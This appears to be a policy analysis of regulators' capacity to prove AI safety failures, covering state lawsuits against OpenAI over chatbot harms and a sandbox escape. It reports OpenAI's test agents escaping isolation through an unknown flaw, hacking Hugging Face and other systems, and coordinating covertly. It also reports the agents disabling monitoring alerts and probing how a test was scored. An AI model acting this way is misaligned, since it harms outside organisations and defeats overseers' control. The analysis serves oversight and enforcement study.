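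The AliExpress case is a useful precedent for AI because the Commission fined the company for inadequate risk management. The Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well it detected illegal goods, had not properly checked whether it employed enough reviewers, and had measured its moderation by a single quantitative indicator. The Straits Times' *AliExpress hit with $812 million fine from EU over sales of* reports that the Commission reduced the fine because the law was new. A frontier developer that misjudges its safeguards could face a similar case under the AI Act.

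Evidence against a frontier AI developer would be harder to get than evidence against AliExpress. Tests showed that AliExpress kept recommending or advertising many illegal products before it removed them. An investigator can see a counterfeit handbag on a website and check a week later whether it is still there. To show that a developer overestimated a safeguard against biological weapons, the European Commission would have to test the safeguard, which takes specialists and probably the developer's cooperation.

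After the fine, AliExpress had until 20 October to propose remedies, and the Commission planned to decide in December whether they were good enough. Temu had to submit its own plan by the end of August, and a case against Shein, another marketplace, was still open in July, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. The Commission's staff must therefore judge one company's remedies while investigating another. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options, so the Commission may also have to defend the decision in court.

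### In-house skill and access to evidence

The table compares the cases by stage, with the European record split between Ireland's data-protection cases and the AliExpress decision.

| Case | Investigating | Filing | Proving | Supervising the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Outside researchers measured emissions in ordinary use; government engineers followed up | Notice of violation, September 2015 | Volkswagen admitted to the software | California rejected the first recall plan |
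| Tesla Autopilot | Mandatory crash reports and in-house specialists | Investigation opened in 2021; no lawsuit | Tesla agreed to a recall | NHTSA saw no difference in the warnings |
| Google search | Contracts, user data and testimony | Lawsuits in 2020 | The government won after a ten-week trial | Technical Committee; appeals pending |
| Irish data protection, to 2021 | 164 major cases | No court filing needed | Four draft decisions in three years | Few orders to supervise |
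| AliExpress | Tests of the website and review of its risk management | Proceedings opened March 2024 | €550 million fine | Plan due October 2026 |

In-house skill does not explain the agencies' success in these cases. The agencies that missed Volkswagen's software for about five years had laboratories full of engineers, but they had the wrong measurements. Once they had the right ones, they established the cause in about a year. The Google case also depended heavily on an expert from outside the government.

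Access to evidence explains the outcomes better. In all four successful cases, the agency could use measurements or documents that the company could not easily withhold, such as road tests, mandatory crash reports, contracts and a public website. This pattern supports the explanation less than it seems to, since no agency wins without evidence. Access was also not enough in Ireland, where the regulator could legally demand documents from the companies but still produced very few decisions.

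The Irish record suggests that an agency's willingness to act matters as much as its skill or its access to evidence. NHTSA may be another example. According to Fortune, it took a hands-off approach to Tesla until the Biden administration arrived, and the investigation began within months of that change. If the agency's leaders did not want a case, more engineers would not have made much difference.

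In-house technical expertise seems most valuable after the company has conceded or lost. Agencies had to decide whether Volkswagen's recall plan, Tesla's new warnings and AliExpress's action plan were adequate, and no outside researcher or whistleblower could decide that for them. That expertise has limits. NHTSA's staff could see that Tesla's warnings had not changed, but only after Tesla had installed the update.

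In frontier AI cases, the evidence available to an agency depends on where the failure happened. When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim has its own logs, much as Apple had copies of Google's contracts. But if a developer skips a safety test, there may be no record outside the company. The agency would then depend on a whistleblower or on documents it compelled the developer to produce. Internal documents transformed the American lawsuits against tobacco companies.

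### Cases that nobody brought

These cases are famous because something unusual happened, so they are a poor guide to what a typical agency achieves. Someone who studied emissions enforcement in 2013 would have found no Volkswagen case and might have concluded that the rules were working. If the West Virginia researchers had tested different cars, there might still have been no Volkswagen case in 2016.

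The FTC investigated Google's search business and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing, although some of its staff had recommended a lawsuit. The Justice Department sued over Google's search contracts almost eight years later and won. The two investigations covered different conduct, so this does not prove that the FTC would have won in 2013. It does show that an assessment of regulators can depend heavily on when it is made, since an observer in 2019 would have counted Google as a company that American regulators could not or would not challenge.

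An agency's inaction usually leaves no record. Ireland is a rare exception, because European law made it possible to count its undecided cases. The studies of the SEC partly avoid the problem of missing records by starting from public restatements.

The bias can also make agencies look bad. Routine technical cases that settle quickly rarely attract the attention that an eight-year airbag investigation does. A fair test would need a list of every serious incident an agency learned of and what it did about each. The incident reports that developers file under SB 53 could form the basis of such a list if California also recorded the cases it decided not to pursue.

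## Which AI cases agencies have brought so far

Agencies had brought several cases against AI companies before California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. To win, an agency may have to prove that the company made a false statement, that its product gives harmful output anyone can reproduce, that a design choice made the product dangerous, or that the company failed to control a danger internally. California's suit appears to be the first to depend mainly on an internal failure.

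The table sorts the main cases by what the agency has to prove. Several involve more than one kind of claim.

| Case | Main thing to prove | Main evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and DoNotPay, 2024 | False statement | Advertisements and a lack of testing | Settled for $193,000 |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | False statement | Advertised error rate | Settled without a penalty |
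| FTC and Workado, 2025 | False statement | Advertised accuracy, compared with test results | Settled by an order |
| Italy and OpenAI, 2024 | Design choice (use of personal data, no age checks) | OpenAI's notices and sign-up process | €15 million fine, reportedly annulled |
| California and xAI, 2026 | Reproducible output | Images made with Grok | Cease-and-desist letter in January |
| Florida and OpenAI, June 2026 | False statements and design choices | Advertisements, chats, studies and press reports | In state court |
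| Eight states and OpenAI, October 2026 | False statements and design choices | Similar, plus OpenAI's disclosures about its agents | In eight state courts |
| California and OpenAI, November 2026 | Internal safety failure and false statements | OpenAI's own reports | In state court |

### False claims and reproducible outputs

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases over deceptive claims about AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The agency didn't have to measure the chatbot's legal skill itself, because advertisers need a reasonable basis for such claims. The following year the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In tests on general writing, the detector was 53% accurate.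 Anyone with a few hundred writing samples of known origin could repeat those tests.

Texas's case against Pieces Technologies looks harder. The company sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations" (false statements generated by the software) below one in 100,000. Disproving that rate would take far fewer summaries than confirming it. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Three severe errors in a sample of 10,000 would be strong evidence against it, because if the advertised rate were true, a sample that size would contain three or more only about once in 6,500 attempts. The state would still have needed doctors to decide which errors were severe. Pieces settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to disclose more about how it calculates such figures.

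None of these three companies was a frontier developer, but Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this and failed to check users' ages. An investigator could establish most of these facts without testing the model. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

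Harmful outputs are also fairly easy to document. By January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, regulators elsewhere opened investigations, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. xAI said that month that it had added measures to make Grok refuse requests for sexualised images of real people. But according to The Standard, Bonta said in February that xAI still let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content. His office was talking to xAI and wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped.

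An investigator can check xAI's statement by buying a subscription and trying the requests. The agency can show what the model produced without knowing how it works. But the evidence may disappear when the company updates its software, so the investigator has to save the results promptly.

### Florida's claims and evidence

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer-protection statute, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

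The complaint mainly accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could give dangerous advice. It also challenges ChatGPT's design, alleging that the chatbot agrees with users too readily, imitates human emotion and prolongs conversations, which brings OpenAI more subscriptions and training data. The free version has no age check, and parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

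Florida's evidence is almost entirely public. The complaint's 128 footnotes mostly cite press articles, academic studies and OpenAI's own posts, and some cite the complaints in three private lawsuits. None cites a document that Florida obtained from OpenAI by subpoena. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads the rest "upon information and belief", which lets it make allegations it has not yet proved.

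Even so, the complaint reveals a surprising amount about what allegedly happened inside OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that a team working on the control of advanced AI received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power after OpenAI had promised 20%.

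Florida did not have to extract any of this from the company. Former employees had talked to journalists, and *The New Yorker* had interviewed more than a hundred people about Altman. Elon Musk's lawyers had also, in effect, done part of the state's discovery. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* points out that other material, including the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came out in May at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

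### What Florida would have to prove

The advertising claims are the simplest, because a lawyer can compare the company's promise with the chatbot's transcripts. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". When researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers, ChatGPT gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury. OpenAI could answer that the researchers tried to get bad responses, so the state might need to show how often ordinary teenagers receive them.

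Some of the studies in the complaint support narrower conclusions than Florida draws from them. One found that people who used AI to diagnose themselves did no better than people without it. That undermines advertisements about managing health with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes diagnosis worse. Another found errors in about 45% of several chatbots' answers about the news, so the figure is not ChatGPT's own error rate.

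Showing that ChatGPT harmed people's minds would be harder still. The complaint cites an MIT study in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day were lonelier after four weeks. The participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. A study of teenagers' dependence on chatbots used their Reddit posts, and teenagers with a problem are more likely to post. Florida would need expert witnesses to defend these inferences, and OpenAI could easily afford experts who disagree.

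The defective-design count raises the most technical question, whether OpenAI could have used a safer design. Florida argues that it could have, but the complaint describes that design only vaguely, as a chatbot without the harmful features. An expert could test the idea by running the same conversations many times on two versions of the model, one trained to agree with users less, and comparing how often each gave dangerous advice.

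That test would probably require OpenAI's cooperation. According to the complaint, five of the incidents it describes involved GPT-4o, and OpenAI has released several newer models since. ChatGPT's memory feature also lets earlier conversations influence later ones, so an investigator with a new account might not get the responses a user received after months of conversation.

Florida alleges in one of its consumer-protection counts that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without the parental consent that federal privacy rules require. Florida has to show that OpenAI actually knew it had users under 13. The state infers this from widespread press coverage, but OpenAI's internal records would be much better evidence.

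### Delay, and an attempt at a shortcut

The children's-privacy count gave OpenAI an argument for moving the case to federal court, which it did on July 2. Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case. In September, after about ten weeks spent on a dispute unrelated to AI safety, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

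On September 28 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. He wants OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards, stop letting minors use ChatGPT and stop advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that the filing is 49 pages long. The court seems not to have ruled on the request by early December.

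The request relies on OpenAI's disclosures and on warnings from insiders. It quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who thought there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, according to WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). The request also cites the Hugging Face attack and Altman's public support for slowing the development of frontier models. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has itself endorsed the restrictions he wants, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

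Quoting OpenAI's warnings costs Florida much less than testing the company's models. But a chief executive can want the whole industry to slow down without agreeing that a county judge should stop only his company. OpenAI told FOX 13 that it had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. That weakens the case for an emergency order, though the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. If Florida gets its injunction, someone will have to decide which safeguards count as independent and adequate, and the reports of the request don't indicate that the state has engineers ready to do that.

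Florida can seek up to $10,000 from OpenAI for each willful violation of the state's consumer-protection statute. Tom's Hardware compares this with New Mexico's suit against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would cost OpenAI $750 million.

### The eight-state suits

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) says the states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Like Florida, the states combine consumer-protection and public-nuisance claims.

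The suits are similar but not identical. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges that OpenAI used manipulative features to encourage compulsive use by minors, and trained ChatGPT to agree with users so readily that this overwhelmed its safeguards. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska also invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act and that West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities. Some states want OpenAI to delete data it collected from minors.

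The eight states that sued OpenAI probably reused earlier work. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes Iowa's petition as saying that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted", a phrase that also appears in Florida's complaint. One phrase is weak evidence of shared drafting, but Florida's complaint and the coverage of the eight suits also both describe the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. Reusing a complaint makes filing cheaper, but it reduces the cost of proving the case much less unless the states also share documents and experts.

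The October suits go further than Florida's original complaint by citing internal safety failures, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the meantime. Kansas's filing describes agents that accessed the internet without permission, hacked other companies and coordinated how to deceive their users. However, these failures support a case that is mainly about chatbot users.

The states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). This would demand far more of the states than anything they must prove about advertising, because there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values. OpenAI would have to provide the proof under the proposed order, but the states' staff or a court would still have to judge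 whether it was good enough.

OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on any of the states' claims.

### The private lawsuits came first

Families began suing OpenAI months before any state did. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed his suicide with ChatGPT at length, sued in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in California that November, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University sued on May 10, 2026, three weeks before Florida's attorney general did.

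These plaintiffs supplied much of the most vivid evidence in the public cases. Florida's civil complaint quotes Raine's conversations directly from his parents' complaint. It quotes the Florida State gunman's chats from the widow's suit, even though Florida prosecutors had reviewed those chats themselves in a parallel criminal investigation. Chats like these are unusual evidence because a user or a bereaved family may have a copy that the developer cannot withhold.

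The states' deception claims are much easier to prove than the private suits from which the states took their examples. A family suing for wrongful death must show that ChatGPT helped cause that particular death, while a state alleging deception only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The state can seek penalties without proving that anyone died as a result.

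Florida's other claims don't have that advantage. In the private suits over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If ChatGPT is not a product, Florida's design-defect and failure-to-warn counts are also at risk. A federal ruling on that point would not bind Florida's state courts, but OpenAI's lawyers would certainly cite it.

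### No known case under SB 53

At least one campaign group has publicly accused a developer of breaking SB 53, but California's attorney general does not appear to have sued for penalties under it. The November suit against OpenAI seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law instead.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating the company's safety framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for models with that classification, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

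OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It did not think the model had that ability. No penalty or public finding appears to have followed.

This should have been one of the easier cases under SB 53, since an investigator could start by comparing two published documents. But OpenAI's answer raises questions about both the wording and what the model could do. A lawyer could argue most of the case if the state rejected OpenAI's reading. If the state accepted it, it would need specialists to measure long-term autonomy, which has no agreed threshold.

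### Do agencies choose easy cases because they lack capacity?

Before November 2026, agencies mostly sued over advertisements, images and chats that they could obtain without a developer's help. This pattern fits the theory that agencies with tight budgets prefer cases that are cheap to win, but there are other good explanations.

Regulators could not use SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for the most capable models before 2026, so the lack of earlier cases under those laws does not show whether regulators had the capacity to bring them. However, they could already use general consumer-protection law, which California is now using against OpenAI over its internal testing.

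Agencies also knew of few internal failures before 2026. California sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, which suggests that this lack of information partly explains why agencies had brought few such cases earlier. However, journalists had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, and almost two years passed before Florida included the allegation in a much broader complaint.

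Visible victims help explain which AI cases agencies have brought. When 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025, their letter cited at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides. Grieving families attract public attention, and their lawsuits provide evidence. Florida's unfairness claims also depend partly on substantial harm to consumers. The rushed test of GPT-4o had no identifiable victim when journalists first reported it.

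Politics probably influenced the timing. According to WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026), the governor had appointed Uthmeier attorney general, and he was seeking election to the post that November. He requested the injunction five weeks before the vote. The eight states sued less than three weeks before it, and six of them were electing attorneys general. But California waited until two weeks after the election, and Florida filed its original suit five months before it. Party loyalty explains even less, because one of the eight states' attorneys general was a Democrat and the other seven were Republicans.

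Political priorities can also stop cases that are technically easy. In 2024, as part of a campaign against deceptive AI, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside the resulting order, although its ability to prove the case had not changed.

Florida's complaint also fits the theory poorly. An office that wanted to avoid technical work would have sued only over the advertisements, but Florida, with a private law firm on the case, also alleged defective design, negligence and addiction. Adding those claims took little work, though, and Florida may expect OpenAI to settle, or may plan to drop the harder claims if the evidence turns out to be weak.

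California's record modestly supports the theory. California has one of the largest state justice departments and its own AI programme, and it brought the first case centred on an internal failure. But OpenAI is also based in California, and even this case draws heavily on reports that OpenAI published. No agency has yet sued a frontier developer over an internal failure that the agency discovered itself.

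A better test would be a credible report of an internal failure that an agency dropped because it lacked the staff to investigate. The Midas Project's complaint is the closest known candidate. It arrived five months before California's budget funded any positions for SB 53. But outsiders cannot tell whether Bonta's office dropped the complaint for lack of staff, agreed with OpenAI's reading of its own framework, or is still investigating.

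## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is the first direct test of whether a public agency can prove a safety failure that happened inside a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI told its models to hack, but only inside a test of how well they could do it. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The test machines could reach the internet only through one internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

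Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI announced the link on July 21 and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among the models involved. It published a technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, published their own reports the same day, according to Fortune. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

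### From the attack to the lawsuit

Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena the next day, October 1 (Grande, 2026, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and said that its inquiry covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models.

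The state sued on November 16, 47 days later. The SEC, by comparison, took an average of almost two years from opening an investigation to its first enforcement filing. California could move faster partly because OpenAI and outside researchers had already published so much.

OpenAI and the state disagree about what the company handed over in those 47 days. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (CyberScoop, cited in The Vanguard, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, because a briefing can inform investigators without giving them any documents to show a judge.

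OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta's office says OpenAI did not answer its detailed questions about those incidents.

California agencies can ask a court to enforce an investigative subpoena. The coverage of the lawsuit mentions no such request. A fight over the subpoena could have taken months without putting any claim before a judge. By suing, Bonta gained access to discovery, but he had to choose his claims before seeing most of the documents.

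### The complaint

The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), compared with 83 for Florida's. It names OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business itself. It also leaves room for the state to name 100 more defendants later.

The state alleges under the UCL that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. It alleges under public nuisance law that the testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users. The complaint describes incidents at software repositories, websites and government databases, including one in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics.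 The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported 80 losses of control, and that nobody has confirmed that each was a cyberattack. One might be an agent that visited a forbidden website, and another a serious break-in. Until the state knows what happened in each incident, the total is evidence that OpenAI had a recurring problem, but weak evidence of how dangerous it was.

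California is seeking money and a court order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

News accounts of the complaint describe only the UCL and nuisance claims. Bonta's office doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it left out SB 53, but the statute would have been awkward to apply to this case.

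OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack under SB 53's narrow incident-reporting rule. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may not cover this test. It applies to tests designed to get a model to deceive its own developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to prove that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

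SB 53 allows a good-faith defence against a claim that a company made a false statement, whereas a misleading statement can violate California's Unfair Competition Law even if the company believed it. A claim that OpenAI broke its own safety framework could also stall over the framework's wording, as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex did.

The UCL is also decades old, so the state's biggest AI case does not have to depend on how a judge reads a new law. If discovery showed that OpenAI had broken a clear promise in its framework, the state could still ask the court for permission to add a claim under SB 53. It could also argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the "unlawful" practices the UCL forbids, although the news accounts mention no such argument.

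### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California had another possible source of leverage. OpenAI needed clearance from Bonta, among other officials, to reorganise its for-profit business in 2025. Shopifreaks reports that he signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments. These included an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general, who also cleared the restructuring, announced that the committee would be able to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

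The power to stop a release would have done little to prevent the July attack, which happened during testing and involved an unreleased model. The committee's reviews could matter more. If the committee examined the model before the test, its records may show what OpenAI knew about the model's hacking ability and what safeguards the committee asked for. If it did not, the state could ask whether OpenAI kept the agreement.

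Breach of the agreement might be easier to prove than nuisance because the state would only have to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. The reported claims do not include breach, possibly because the agreement's wording does not cover internal tests or because the state wants to see the committee's records first.

Bonta's office had obtained safety commitments from OpenAI well before the attack, but no public account seems to describe the office checking OpenAI's test systems in the meantime. A coalition that includes Economic Security California has pressed Bonta to evaluate whether the foundation has kept its commitments and provides independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project.

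### What the state has to prove

A judge will decide the UCL claim without a jury, under a 2020 ruling by California's Supreme Court. The table shows the likely sources of evidence on each main question.

| Question | Already public | Needs discovery | Needs an expert witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI promise? | Its statements about testing | Drafts, and any internal doubts about them | Hardly at all |
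| What did it know? | Its admission about weak monitoring | Alerts, emails, engineering tickets, testimony | To interpret the alerts |
| Was the attack foreseeable? | Earlier warnings and escapes | Risk assessments made before the test | To say what a careful developer would have expected |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | Reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Network settings, monitoring logs, cost of alternatives | To compare the test with industry practice |
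| What harm did it do? | Accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face | Details of the other incidents, victims' logs | To estimate the danger of something worse |
| What should the court order? | OpenAI's announced improvements | Its current test systems | To define safeguards and check that they work |

California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The claim of constant oversight is much easier to check than the claim of strict controls, because people can disagree about what counts as strict. A company that was watching constantly should not have learned so late that its agents had attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days.

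OpenAI could argue that it addressed these statements to researchers and policymakers, and that nobody buys a ChatGPT subscription because of them. California courts have taken a fairly broad view of which statements the UCL covers. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court let a UCL suit proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, although those statements were not ordinary advertisements. The state would still have to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the people who received them.

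OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR. This may be the state's best public evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, but a lot depends on when the researchers said so. If they asked for better monitoring in May and a manager refused, OpenAI knowingly took a risk. The admission would not show that if the researchers reached their view only while reviewing the attack in August.

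California alleges that OpenAI either ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state can use either claim, but it needs different evidence for each, because ignoring a sign suggests that someone knew about the danger, while missing it suggests poor monitoring. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida's request for an injunction described several dozen hacks by OpenAI's agents, including attempts against two US government agencies, as happening without the company's knowledge. That description supports an argument about poor monitoring but makes it harder to claim that OpenAI knew.

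Emails, alerts and employees could settle much of this. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama has demanded the names of those at OpenAI who raised a safety concern.

Some of the most alarming material in the complaint is too recent to prove what OpenAI knew in July. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research which found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Both reports are still relevant to whether a court needs to intervene now.

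California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, told KQED that the job had focused partly on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system.

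These warnings are less specific than they look. A researcher had challenged Mythos to escape, so that episode didn't show what a model would do unprompted. OpenAI's agents also used a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI can say that it expected escape attempts in general but could not have predicted this one. The state's expert would answer that a developer testing models that are skilled at hacking should assume they'll find unknown flaws, because that is part of what the test measures. I think the state has the stronger argument on the public record, but OpenAI's own risk assessments from before the test would be far more persuasive than either side's expert testimony.

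The public reports explain how the agents got out, but a court will also want to know what safeguards a careful developer would have used. The state can use OpenAI's technical report as evidence against the company. The METR and Redwood reports are hearsay, meaning statements made outside court by someone other than the defendant, so the state would probably need the METR and Redwood researchers to testify or its own expert to examine the underlying records.

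The reports may also conflict on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI first said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The difference could affect which safeguard would have been better, since hiding the answers would not stop an agent that was investigating the scoring. Only someone who can read the agents' transcripts could say which account is right.

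OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misaligned behaviour. California's rules of evidence generally bar the use of later improvements to prove earlier negligence, so the state will have to show from other evidence that better isolation was practical in July and what it would have cost.

**Harm.** The state can win penalties under the UCL without proving that anyone lost money, but a nuisance claim requires a danger that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is one company, and when OpenAI disclosed the attack, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data. The state therefore relies on possible future harm, and mentions attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial systems. According to Myrow, OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe.

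An expert would need details of the 80 incidents, and probably access to the unreleased model, to show that something much worse was likely. Victims' logs would help because OpenAI does not control them. But they record only what reached the victim, so the expert couldn't use them to work out how often agents tried to escape and failed.

The state's other financial claims also depend on harm or gain. OpenAI received no payment from Hugging Face for the attack, so it has no obvious payment to return, though the state might argue that misled subscribers deserve refunds. Any profits for OpenAI to surrender would also be hard to identify. The test itself earned nothing, so an economist would have to estimate what OpenAI gained by testing less carefully.

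OpenAI will probably argue that it has already fixed the problem and that a court has nothing left to order. Its October disclosure weakens that argument, but it also makes an effective order harder to write, because requiring monitoring will not achieve much if agents can disable it. The order would also have to keep the monitors out of the agents' reach, say how quickly a person must respond to an alert, and let someone independent try to defeat the system. Lawyers can draft these requirements, but they would need a specialist to judge whether they are the right ones.

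### What the penalties could come to

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, the most the UCL allows. The table illustrates how much the total for the two named defendants depends on what the court counts as a violation, and is not a forecast.

| What counts as a violation | Number | One defendant | Two defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
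| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Each person who received a misleading statement (invented number) | 100,000 | $250 million | $500 million |

The figure of 17,000 actions comes from Hugging Face's first account of the attack. A court might well refuse to treat each action as a separate violation, since OpenAI made one set of decisions about the test and the agents then carried out the actions. Earlier cases offer more support for counting misleading statements as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications, roughly 240,000 in total, and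 set a penalty of $1,250 for each. OpenAI's statements about testing probably reached fewer people in a form the state can count.

Counting only the 80 incidents would produce $400,000 in penalties, which is less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 and would not cover the cost of the lawsuit.

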